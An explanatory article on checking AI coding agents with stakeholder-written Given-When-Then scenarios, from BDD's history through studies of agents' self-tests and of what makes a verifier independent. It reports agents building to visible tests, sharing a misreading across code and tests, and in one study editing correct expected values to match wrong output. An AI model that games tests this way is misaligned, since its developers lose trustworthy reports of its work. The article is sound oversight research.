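# Given-When-Then scenarios written by stakeholders as an independent check on AI coding agents

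## What is a Given-When-Then scenario, and why use one to check a coding agent?

A Given-When-Then scenario is a short example, in ordinary language, of how a piece of software should behave. It gives a starting situation, an action and the outcome that someone expects. Here is one from a shop that sells household goods online:

```
Scenario: Refund for a lamp
  Given a lamp ordered on 1 March and delivered on 10 March
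  When the customer asks for a refund on 5 April
  Then it is accepted
```

The format comes from behaviour-driven development (BDD), a practice in which stakeholders agree on examples like this one with developers and testers before anyone writes the code. Stakeholders are the people who need the software, such as users, customers, business experts and anyone else who answers for what it must do. They don't need to know how to program. BDD dates from the mid-2000s, when human developers wrote the code. AI systems now write a lot of code, test it and report that it is finished, so the format may also be useful as an outside check on their work.

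### From request to "done"

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a request, edits code, runs commands and tests, and decides for itself when it is finished. It runs a language model in a loop. A program sends the model the request, and the model replies with either a message or a tool call, which is an instruction to do something such as open a file, change a line or run the tests. The program carries out the instruction, adds the result to the model's input and queries the model again. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company's agent repeats this until the model sends the user a message instead of making another tool call. The message may be a question, but it is often a report that the work is complete.

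A coding agent checks its own work as part of a task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and lists running tests as one way for the agent to verify its work. For ordinary requests, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. So the system that did the work also decides whether it is done. Tests usually support that judgment, but the agent may have written them too.

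Suppose the shop asks such an agent to write its refund feature. The policy on the shop's website reads "items can be returned within 30 days", which leaves out when the 30 days begin. The shop means 30 days from delivery, but the agent writes code that counts from the order date. It then writes a test to check that the software rejects a return on 5 April for an order placed on 1 March. That is 35 days after the order, so the code rejects the return, the test passes, and the agent reports that refunds work.

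### Tests and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides any test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. Its running example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run it on 1900 and see that it returns "no", but to call that answer correct, the tester also needs to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

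A tester can look up the right answer for leap years, but for most programs nobody has the right answers ready, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, an earlier survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that Mughal and Bilal build on, defines it as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. According to the survey, a human has to judge the behaviour when no automatic oracle exists.

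Mughal and Bilal add the question of authority, meaning what a person could cite to defend a test's verdict. If the expected result comes from the existing code, the test will detect a later change in behaviour but miss any bug that is already there. The expected result may instead come from a written description of what the software should do, which for them includes a scenario like the shop's. Or it may come only from what a model learned in training. Two tests can look the same even though their expected results come from different sources. Just over half of the reviewed studies reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal's ranking of these sources is a conceptual claim rather than a measurement, and they concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide in practice than a well-tested program.

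The agent's refund test fits this scheme awkwardly. Its oracle arguably came from a specification, the written policy, but the policy didn't give the starting date. The agent filled it in, once for the code and once for the test. This produced a shared misreading, a wrong understanding of the request that appears in both the code and its test, so that the two agree. A test with wrong expectations passes on faulty code, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) observes, and that pass looks like any other on the screen.

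A different type of test would not have helped by itself, because what matters for the refund is who chose the expected result. Developers distinguish unit tests from acceptance tests. A unit test exercises one small piece of code, such as the function that counts the days, and the programmer who wrote that code normally writes the test. Methods & Tools' *Using Customer Acceptance Tests to Drive Agile Software Development* describes test-driven development (TDD), in which programmers write unit tests for each bit of functionality and then the code that makes them pass. An acceptance test checks the software from the customer's side, in this case whether the person with the lamp gets the money back, whichever functions do the counting. That is closer to what the shop cares about, but an agent can write acceptance tests too, and one that counts from the order date will pass just as the unit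 test did.

### Where the format came from

Customers were defining acceptance tests before BDD, in Extreme Programming, a method of the late 1990s built on short work cycles and constant contact with the customer. *Essential XP* explains that a requirement starts as a few words on a card, just enough to remind everyone of the topic, and the customer and programmers then talk it through. At the start of a cycle, the customer defines the acceptance tests by telling the programmers how she will confirm that they have done what she needs. The programmers build the feature and make her tests run.

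Ward Cunningham's tool Fit let customers put such tests into tables. *The Art of Agile Development* (Shore and Warden, 2010) gives the example of a rule about deleting invoices. Anybody may delete an invoice that has not been sent, but only managers and administrators may delete one that has, and the system must keep a copy of it for the auditors. The customer draws a table with one column for whether the invoice is "sent", one for the user's role and one for the answer. "Sent" turns out to cover printing, exporting, posting to the web and emailing, because a customer might have seen the invoice after any of these. A programmer who had heard only the word "sent" could easily have settled on email as its meaning, much as the agent settled on one meaning of "within 30 days".

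In Fit, programmers write a small piece of code, called a fixture, that feeds each row of the table to the software. Customers can then add their own rows. Shore, who had taught the method, later turned against the automation because he found the upkeep of the tables unacceptable and decided that the value had been in the conversation. His objection is serious, and it applies to automated scenarios too.

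BDD grew out of difficulties that Daniel Terhorst-North, then writing as Dan North, ran into while using and teaching TDD. Programmers kept asking him where to start, what to test and what to call their tests. His colleague Chris Stevenson had written a utility that turned test names into plain sentences, such as "finds customer by id". When programmers named their tests in business terms, people from the business could read the result. North began writing each name as a sentence about what the code should do, and found that saying "behaviour" instead of "test" cleared up much of the confusion. At the end of 2003 he started JBehave, a test-running tool that avoided the word "test".

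In late 2004 he described all this to Chris Matts, a business analyst, who remarked that it sounded like analysis, the work of finding out what a business needs. Together they wrote the Given-When-Then template for stating when a feature is acceptable. One of their examples was a cash machine. Given an account overdrawn past its limit and a valid card, when the customer requests cash, then the machine shows a rejection, pays out nothing and returns the card. Terhorst-North told the story again in a November 2026 podcast. Bien's summary, *How Behaviour-Driven Development (BDD) Happened* (2026), traces BDD to "teaching TDD without the word test", then covers how examples, and rules enforced outside the language model, apply to work with coding agents.

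Cucumber, the best-known tool for running scenarios, followed in 2008. Its creator, Aslak Hellesøy, recalls in InfoQ's *BDD Tool Cucumber is 10 Years Old* (2018) that he took the part that read Given-When-Then out of RSpec, a testing tool for the Ruby language, and developed it separately. He called the plain-language format Gherkin. Users downloaded Cucumber 20 million times in 2017. Meanwhile, books by Gojko Adzic and others spread the wider practice of using realistic examples as both the requirement and the test, known as specification by example.

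The practice changed as it became popular. Hellesøy says in the same interview that most Cucumber users write their scenarios after the code and treat them purely as tests. He recommends an ordinary testing tool if no customer or expert is going to read the scenarios. Coding agents can also produce pages of Gherkin, so the Given-When-Then format is not evidence that a stakeholder had any part in writing a scenario.

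### The conversation before the writing

Rose (2026), in *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, divides BDD as teams practise it today into discovery, formulation and automation. Discovery is a workshop, which many teams hold as a meeting of "three amigos" (one person from the business, one developer and one tester) who look for examples that would expose a misunderstanding. At the shop, the developer might ask when the 30 days start. The manager says they start on delivery, but had never thought to write that down because everybody in the shop knows it. The tester then asks about an order that arrives in two boxes a week apart, and the manager has to find out.

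In formulation, somebody turns the examples into scenarios that stakeholders can read and developers can build from, and the stakeholders review them. In automation, developers write the code that lets a tool run each line. A new scenario should fail at first, since the feature does not exist yet. Rose warns that discovery will not succeed unless the product owner, who speaks for the business within the team, is available, nor will formulation unless stakeholders actually review the scenarios.

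This conversation could have prevented the refund error. If the request had said "from delivery", the agent would probably have counted from delivery. But people leave out what seems obvious to them, and an agent can misread even a clear request. The shop still has the example with its dates after the meeting, and can run it against the agent's code.

### Scenario, step definitions, software

To run a scenario, a tool needs a layer that connects the sentences to the program. Cucumber's documentation shows three layers: the steps in Gherkin, the step definitions, and the system that the definitions act on.

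The scenario is plain text. According to *Given When Then* (2013), the Given lines describe the state of the world before the behaviour, the When line describes the behaviour, and the Then lines describe the changes that should follow. The lamp scenario mentions no function, button or database, so the manager can read it and say whether it is true.

Step definitions, or glue code, are ordinary program code, one piece for each kind of line. The Cucumber Book's *Step Definitions* places them right on the boundary between the business's domain and the programmer's. For the lamp they might look like this in JavaScript:

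```
Given("a lamp ordered on {date} and delivered on {date}",
  function (ordered, delivered) {
    this.order = shop.addOrder("lamp", ordered, delivered)
  })

When("the customer asks for a refund on {date}",
  function (day) {
    this.answer = shop.requestRefund(this.order, day)
  })

Then("it is accepted",
  function () {
    assert.equal(this.answer, "accepted")
  })
```

Each {date} marks a place where Cucumber picks a date out of the sentence, once a programmer has defined what a date looks like. Underneath is the software, here the agent's refund code, which comes down to one comparison:

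```
accept the refund if (day of request - day of order) <= 30
```

Cucumber runs the scenario line by line. It matches the Given line to its definition, which creates an order with both dates. The When line sends a refund request for 5 April and stores the response. The software computes 35 days and returns "rejected". The Then line compares this with the expected "accepted", and because they differ, Cucumber marks the scenario as failed. If the code had counted from delivery, it would have counted 26 days and accepted the refund.

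The expected answer came from the shop, and the step definitions only connected it to the software. They can do this wrongly, for instance by passing the delivery date where the order date belongs, and the scenario would then pass on the faulty code. The scenario could also have missed the error if the manager had chosen different dates. A refund on 20 March, 19 days after the order and 10 after delivery, would have been allowed under both readings.

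A failure also needs interpreting because, according to Rose, it can mean that nobody has built the feature yet, that the code has a defect, or that the scenario is wrong or out of date. In the lamp example, the agent's test and the shop's scenario require opposite answers to the same refund request. The shop, not the agent, has the authority to decide which is right, because it sets the refund policy.

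Gotopia's *Spec-Driven Development Is Back. But Not How You Think* summarises a conversation in which Terhorst-North and Adzic suggest a similar division of labour. They expect little from giving an AI system a complete specification and waiting for a finished product. They favour short rounds of feedback in which the AI does more of the structural work, while people supply domain knowledge and judge whether the software does what was intended. Scenarios are one way to write that knowledge in a form a machine can run. The proposal is that a scenario from someone who knows the need can expose an error that the agent has made in both its code and its tests.

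## What does it show when an agent passes its own tests?

The shop's agent put the same mistake into its refund code and its refund test, so the test passed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes this and two other ways an agent's own tests can pass without showing that the work is good. The agent can work to the tests instead of the request, its code and tests can share a misreading, or the code can be right but the tests don't cover part of it, so nobody notices when a later change breaks that part.

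### Three ways to pass

An agent can work to the tests because they cover only a few of the inputs a program will receive. Suppose the refund tests use three orders. A program that counts the days properly will pass, but so will one that just lists those three orders with their right answers. An agent that stops as soon as the tests pass has no reason to prefer the program that counts. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked to build a software library satisfied the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Sion and April also point to SpecBench, a benchmark on which agents passed nearly all the visible tests but still failed hidden ones.

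If an agent's code and tests are based on the same misreading, like the one about refunds, the tests will pass even when the agent is under no pressure to make them pass. Adding more tests based on that reading won't help, because they will pass too.

In the remaining case, the code starts out correct. If the agent had counted from delivery, as the shop wants, but had tested only orders that arrived on the day they were placed, refunds would work at first. If another agent tidied up the code a month later and switched the count to the order date, every test would still pass, but the shop would turn away the customer with the lamp. Of the three problems, Sion and April ran into only this one in their own experiment.

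Thin tests can do harm sooner than that. If the code is already wrong in the part they leave out, a pass hides an existing bug, and most of the studies below are about code of that kind. At the extreme, a test checks nothing. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) counted tests that still passed after the researchers replaced the function under test with an empty stand-in. The share of such tests was lowest in Python, higher in C++, and highest in Rust.

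To find out how often code that passes an agent's own tests is good, researchers run the finished code against hidden tests, which the agent never sees.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. The hidden tests for each change were ones the developers had added, which failed before the change and passed after it. A language model used the developers' tests to write a request for each change, without seeing their code. Models from three different families then checked that the request mentioned everything the hidden tests required.

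An agent received the 20 requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and built on the code it had left from the previous request. After each submission, a separate program ran the hidden tests for all the requests so far, without giving the agent any feedback. The next request followed whether or not the work was right. Ten agents went through every chain eight times.

The agents completed 95% of individual requests, but on chains of requests, only 51% of attempts on average ended with a project that passed every hidden test, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Across all agents, 39% of attempts finished without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

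This is partly because each request had around a 3–6% chance of causing a first mistake, and that chance did not fall as the chain went on. At 5%, about 36% of chains (0.95^20) would have no mistake after 20 requests. It is also because agents eventually fixed only 14–33% of the test failures that arose during a chain, and requests made on broken code failed about twice as often as those made on sound code.

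Agents ran some tests before submitting in 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and they accounted for 59% of the failures. These figures imply that submissions without a passing run failed about 9% of the time, a difference of less than one percentage point. This compares different requests, and agents may have tested more thoroughly where the work was harder, which would hide some of the value of testing. Even so, the difference is very small for a result that the agent treats as its reason to stop.

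Every model's most common first failure was breaking something that already worked. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (small wrappers that alter what a function does) that it had written for request 8, in a conversation it no longer had. It searched the project's history for old behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, and concluded that there was nothing earlier to preserve. It redesigned them, and two hidden tests for request 8 then failed.

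Passing tests can be stronger evidence that a patch is correct when someone other than the agent wrote them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) sorted 893 runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, by what the agent was running when its tests first passed. In about half the runs, the agent was running the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 72% of those patches were correct, compared with 60% when it had run only a script of its own. But the agent relied only on its own script in 5% of the runs, and tasks where the right test file is easy to find may be easier in general.

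### Tests that reject correct code

Cuadron and Gupta also evaluated the agents' tests separately from their code. They had four models write test suites from the request alone, eight suites for one request in each project. They then ran each suite on the developers' implementation, which was known to be correct, and on wrong implementations of the same request by the model that wrote the suite.

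| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites that ran at all | 89% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Suites that passed on the correct human code | 56% | 36% | 30% | 42% |
| Suites that failed on wrong code | 13% | 69% | 51% | 84% |
| Projects with wrong code to try | 7 | 8 | 10 | 20 |

The row about correct code gives the firmer evidence. Three of the four models wrote suites that rejected a correct implementation more often than they accepted it. Some of those suites may have required a detail that the request left open, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the request, but the effect on a team relying on the test results is the same.

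The percentages in the row about wrong code are based on only 7 to 20 projects per model, because a model's suites could be run on wrong code only in projects where that model had produced some. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, from 43% to 93% for Kimi K3 and from 1% to 29% for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 has the highest score, 84%, but its suites also failed on most of the correct code, and a suite that failed on everything would score 100% in this row.

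Many of the test suites that a model writes from the request are wrong, yet agents often finish with all their tests passing. One difference is that the suites in the table were never adjusted to fit any code, while a working agent can change its tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault and changes one of them. Sometimes it corrects a bad test, but it may also change a good one to match the code, and the final pass looks the same in both cases.

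### Asking for a second look

An agent's review of the finished work may not be a reliable check. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 2,180 implementations each to accept or reject. The models could run the code and write their own tests, but they were right 53% of the time. Every wrong implementation was paired with a correct one by the same author, so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right half the time.

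The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, accepting 68–82% of their own wrong implementations. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted the correct implementation and rejected its wrong counterpart in 19% of pairs.

An outside verdict did help in another experiment. Each time a request failed its hidden tests, the agent was told only that verification had failed and got one round to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could have been chance. Restarting the agent on the same broken code without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the message and not from a second attempt. After a successful repair,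 the next request failed no more often than it would on code that had never been wrong.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent that knows only that something is wrong may change things that were right. Cuadron and Gupta also tried naming the failing tests with two models, and doing so once achieved about as much as rejecting the work three times without explanation.

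The 59% probably overestimates what a person could do. The message came from the same hidden tests that later graded the chain, so it was always correct and always concerned something that affected the grade. A stakeholder will miss some faults and object to some things that are fine. Cuadron and Gupta simulated mistaken objections by rejecting correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half removed most of the gain. They did not test the effect of missed faults, which seem the more likely problem with a handful of examples.

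### Holding the request constant

Agents that pass their own tests may have had easier requests than agents that don't. If easy requests lead to both passing self-tests and correct code, a pass can seem to predict correct code even if it adds no information. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent's Hunyuan team, allows a fairer comparison. It has 73 tasks built from project histories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages, with hidden tests at every stage. Unlike in BOBA-Bench, the agent works in a single conversation throughout.

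Ten agents attempted all the tasks, passing 62.7% of first stages and completing 28.5% of whole features. In about three quarters of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

For the fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues look at one stage of one task at a time. In an invented example, seven of ten agents finish a stage with passing self-tests, and four of those seven (57%) also pass the hidden tests. The other three finish with a failing self-test, and one of them (33%) passes the hidden tests. The stage contributes the pair 57% and 33%. Wang and colleagues exclude stages where every agent had the same self-test result, since there is nothing to compare. They then average the pairs, weighting each stage equally however its agents were split.

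At 161 stages, some agents passed their own tests and others failed. Hidden-test success averaged 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. If self-tests were perfect, the figures would be 100% and 0%. Even the five-point gap might overstate how informative a pass is, because the method holds the request constant but not the agent. A stronger agent may be better at both writing code and getting its tests to pass. Each agent also builds on its own earlier code, which in some cases already contained a mistake. Only 367 attempts ended with a failing self-test, so each comparison can have averaged little more than two failing agents.

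Almost half of the work with a failing self-test was good, presumably because some of those tests were wrong or had nothing to do with the new feature. In 321 of the 367 cases, the agent attributed the failure to a problem that was unrelated or already there. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code as it stood before the stage, but it did so just 23 times.

A pass on the agent's own tests was least reliable when the agent had failed the previous stage without being told, which is when a team would most need to rely on it. In those cases, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's tests also passed the hidden tests.

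### Covering every criterion

A natural response is to ask for more thorough tests. The FeatureArc requests came with acceptance criteria, a list of what the feature must do to be accepted. Three language models read each agent's work and recorded whether its checks covered all of the criteria or only some. A human who labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers agreed with them 89% of the time.

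More thorough checks did help. With the same stage-by-stage method, hidden-test success was 50.4% where the checks exercised every criterion and 38.5% where they exercised only some. That difference is bigger than the one between work that passed its own checks and work that failed them, but about half of the thoroughly checked work still failed the hidden tests.

Many of those failures came from a mistake at an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues excluded these, which left 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code and its own tests covered every criterion and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. The cause was wrong logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of these stages. In another 24.3%, the agent had missed a case or built only part of what the request asked for.

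The first figure combines two kinds of error. An agent can understand the request but make a coding mistake, or it can misunderstand the request and faithfully code its misunderstanding. Only the second is a shared misreading. Even a check that covers a criterion can approve the wrong answer, as the agent's refund test did with the 30-day rule.

The agents could also have known what behaviour the hidden tests required. Wang checked a sample of 60 of these stages by hand. A specification stated the behaviour outright in 34 of them. The behaviour followed from the specifications in another 12, and from the code that the agent started with in the other 14.

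### Telling weak tests from wrong ones

The FeatureArc figures cannot distinguish tests that did not check the faulty behavior from tests that expected the wrong result. Running the agent's tests on a correct program, if one is available, is a simple way to tell them apart. Tests that pass were valid but too weak to catch the agent's mistake, while tests that fail expected the wrong result.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TDD-Agent* with three models, all older or smaller than most of those above. They removed 455 functions from eight Python projects and had an agent write tests for each missing function, then the function itself. The agent could revise both for up to ten rounds. It never saw the project's own tests, which the researchers used for grading.

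Most of the failures were "matched failures", in which the agent's code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests. Running the agent's tests from these cases on the original, correct functions revealed two causes, both of which occurred with all three models. Some test suites passed on the correct code and were too weak to catch the agent's error. Others failed on it because the agent had written a wrong expectation and then code that met it.

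Writing tests can still improve an agent's code a great deal, even if the tests give an outsider little evidence about which parts are wrong. The system beat a widely used coding agent with all three models. With GPT-5-mini, for instance, it completed 78% of the functions instead of 61%. Letting the agent revise its tests also worked better than freezing them after the first draft, which often contained errors. At most 8.1% of any model's failures were cases where the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to protect bad code.

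Engineering calculations show more clearly how an error gets into both the code and its tests. Finite element analysis, for example, predicts how a structure will bend or vibrate by dividing it into many small pieces and solving equations for them together. The tasks come with explicit mathematics, which leaves less room for dispute about what the request meant. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines how agents had tested 249 finished programs that they submitted and that failed an independent check.

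In 71 of the 249 (28.5%), the program and the expected results shared an error or an assumption that the agent had not checked. One task was to compute the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used the same interpretation to work out the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

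In a related task, the same model, Kimi K3, had a test that contained the correct stress, but the program's output didn't match it. The model replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the output. Hamdi and colleagues found 30 cases in which an agent had changed a test, or its reading of the result, to get around a disagreement. An agent that controls its own tests can make them pass by editing them.

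Thin or vague testing was still much more common than a shared error. In 73% of the failures, the agent's tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested one program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted one. In 70%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can easily have, such as a symmetric matrix. One GPT-5.6 Luna test allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so a structure that didn't move at all would have passed. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some failures fell under more than one heading.

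Hamdi and colleagues included only failed submissions in this part of the study, so these figures don't show how often a program that passes its test suite is correct. The classification is also a matter of judgment. Three language models sorted the cases and agreed completely on 104 of them, and a fourth decided the other 145.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents running on different models. One wrote the code. The other wrote tests from the task description without seeing the code, and only it could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three tries was 88.8%, the highest in the study. The best agent working alone, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%. Neither Astra nor Fable ran alone in the same kind of set-up, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the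 roles.

### What the hidden tests stand for

Every result in this section treats a hidden test as the truth. In BOBA-Bench, FeatureArc and the TDD-Agent study, the projects' developers wrote most of the tests. In the finite-element study, the benchmark's creators supplied reference programs. Nobody consulted these people as users of the software. Cuadron and Gupta state that their benchmark measures correctness against fixed tests, not user intent.

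The hidden tests can be too strict. Cuadron and Gupta had a model re-run the failures that looked like the benchmark's fault, and it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. In such cases the agent's own tests may have reflected a reasonable reading of the request, but the study still counts them as having missed a mistake.

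They can also be too lenient, which matters more for the refund. In BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc, a model that could see the developers' tests wrote the requests, and the researchers then tried to make sure that the requests left out nothing the tests would need. This is sensible for a benchmark, since an agent should not lose marks for failing to guess, but it excludes cases like the shop's, where the most important fact was in the manager's head. These studies therefore show that agents misread requests that contain the answer, but not how often agents go wrong because the answer is missing from the request.

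If the shop's original developers had also read "within 30 days" as counting from the order, they would have written their tests to match. A benchmark built from their project would have used those tests as its hidden tests, and the agent's refund code would have passed.

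## What makes a check independent of the work it checks?

The independence of a scenario file depends on who decided the expected outcomes and when, who can edit them, who wrote the step definitions, and how much the agent can see. A check is usually called independent if someone other than the builder wrote it, but that test is too coarse because another author can make the same mistake.

Suppose the shop also sells gift vouchers. Its website gives them a life of 12 months. Last spring the manager extended this to 24 months, told the staff and forgot about the website. The agent builds the voucher feature from the website, so its code refuses a voucher bought 14 months ago. The shop might have either of these scenario files to check it with:

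| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided the expected outcomes? | The manager, from memory | A second AI model, from the website |
| When? | Before the agent started | Before the agent started |
| Who can edit the file? | The manager and the agent | Only the manager |
| Who wrote the step definitions? | The agent | A programmer at the shop |
| What can the agent see? | The whole file | None of it |

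File B doesn't help here, although it looks much more secure. The model that wrote it relied on the same outdated page as the agent, so it wrote a scenario in which the shop refuses the voucher, and the agent's code passes.

File A has the right answer, so it correctly fails on the agent's code. But the agent could then make the scenario pass by changing "accepted" to "refused", or by writing a step definition that gives every test voucher today's date. Timing also matters, because if the manager had written the file after trying out the finished software, some expected outcomes might just have described what the software did.

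### Requirement, specification and program

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (Zave and Jackson, 1997) separates what people need from what the software must do to meet that need. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* explains the paper's two starting terms for students: the environment is the part of the real world that matters to a project, and the machine is the computer system that the project will build and connect to it. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the environment. A specification describes how the machine should behave where it meets the environment, and a program makes it behave that way. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. For example, it is a requirement that customers should be able to spend a voucher for 24 months, even if the website or the code sets a different limit.

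Sion and April use this distinction to state two conditions for correct software. R is the requirement, S the specification, P the program, and W a set of assumptions about the world:

```
S and W together guarantee R
P satisfies S
```

The assumptions are necessary because the machine has access to so little of the world. The voucher code can read the purchase date in the shop's records, but it can't verify that the customer bought the voucher that day.

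Sion and April then describe four gaps between what a stakeholder needs and what happens once the software is in use. The voucher examples are invented.

| Gap | Lies between | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | The website gives 12 months, but the shop honours 24 | A person who knows the need |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The code counts a year as 360 days | Tests based on the specification |
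| Evaluation | The tests the agent can see and the specification | The visible tests try only vouchers one month and three years old, so code with a two-month limit passes | Tests the agent cannot see |
| Model | The assumptions and the real world | Supermarkets buy vouchers in bulk and sell them months later, so the recorded date is too early | Experience in live use |

According to Sion and April, checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. If someone correctly works out a scenario's expected outcome from the website, any program that follows the website will pass, whatever the shop really does. Hiding the scenario from the agent doesn't change this. A scenario the manager writes from their own knowledge can contradict the website and so reveal the error. The manager might also know about the supermarkets and write a scenario for them, so a stakeholder's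 examples can cover part of the model gap too.

Careful reading of a specification can still reveal ambiguities or contradictions. The AI verifiers in Sion and April's experiment produced questions about such problems. But none of the questions was about whether an administrator may read other people's documents, which Sion and April had used as an example of an open question.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 doesn't specify whether to keep one of the 2s or remove both. A more formal specification doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but a function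 that always returns an empty list satisfies that. One example from a person who wanted the function, such as 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 having 2 and 3 in common, would have ruled out that function.

But a stakeholder's name on a scenario doesn't show where the expected answer came from. If the manager had copied the 12 months from the website, file A would have been as useless as file B. The manager can also be wrong about what customers need.

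### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build critical software call this checking verification and validation, and they have worked out rules for keeping checkers separate from builders. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* explains that verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether the system meets its operational goals. Verification therefore covers the conformance gap, while validation must also cover the requirement gap.

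The main standard for this work is IEEE 1012, which the engineers' professional body IEEE (2025) last revised in an edition published in August 2025. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or first test any tools they share with the developers for errors that could hide a fault.
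- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when. It can report its findings without asking the developers for approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

NASA names the same three kinds of independence in its software handbook. A team can have one kind without another. The National Academies give the example of a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which reported to the centre's director rather than to the space shuttle programme. That gave it managerial independence, but part of its money came from the shuttle programme, so it wasn't financially independent.

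Full independence on all three counts is the norm for software whose failure could kill people. But the US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

Sion and April adapt the scheme to coding agents. In their version, technical independence means that the verifier has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own control program does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace the condition about money with one about incentives, under which the verifier must not have a goal that depends on the builder's success. A reviewing agent that the coding agent starts, instructs and can overrule fails the managerial condition even if it runs on another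 company's model. People can also fail the incentive condition. For example, a manager who has promised the voucher feature by Christmas has a reason to avoid writing scenarios that could delay it.

These rules limit what one party can do to the other's work, but two people who have never met can still make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence on this question is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. N-version programming aims to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. Reliability calculations usually assumed that the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes another's neither more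 nor less likely.

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and they received answers to their questions by email so that nobody would accidentally reveal information in conversation. Each program had to pass its own acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

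The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. To see whether their failures were independent, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate and worked out how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance:

```
P(none fail)        = (1 - p1)(1 - p2) ... (1 - p27)
P(two or more fail) = 1 - P(none fail) - P(exactly one fails)
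```

If the programs failed independently, a million inputs would be expected to produce about 127 shared failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A little over two standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

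In the published counts, Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 inputs, or 0.09% of the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and Program 20 also failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed on the same input.

Contact between the students is unlikely to explain the common faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they judged that none of the common faults came from a defect in it. Some parts of the problem may just have been harder than others. For example, the programs had to detect when three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student covered only one of these cases.

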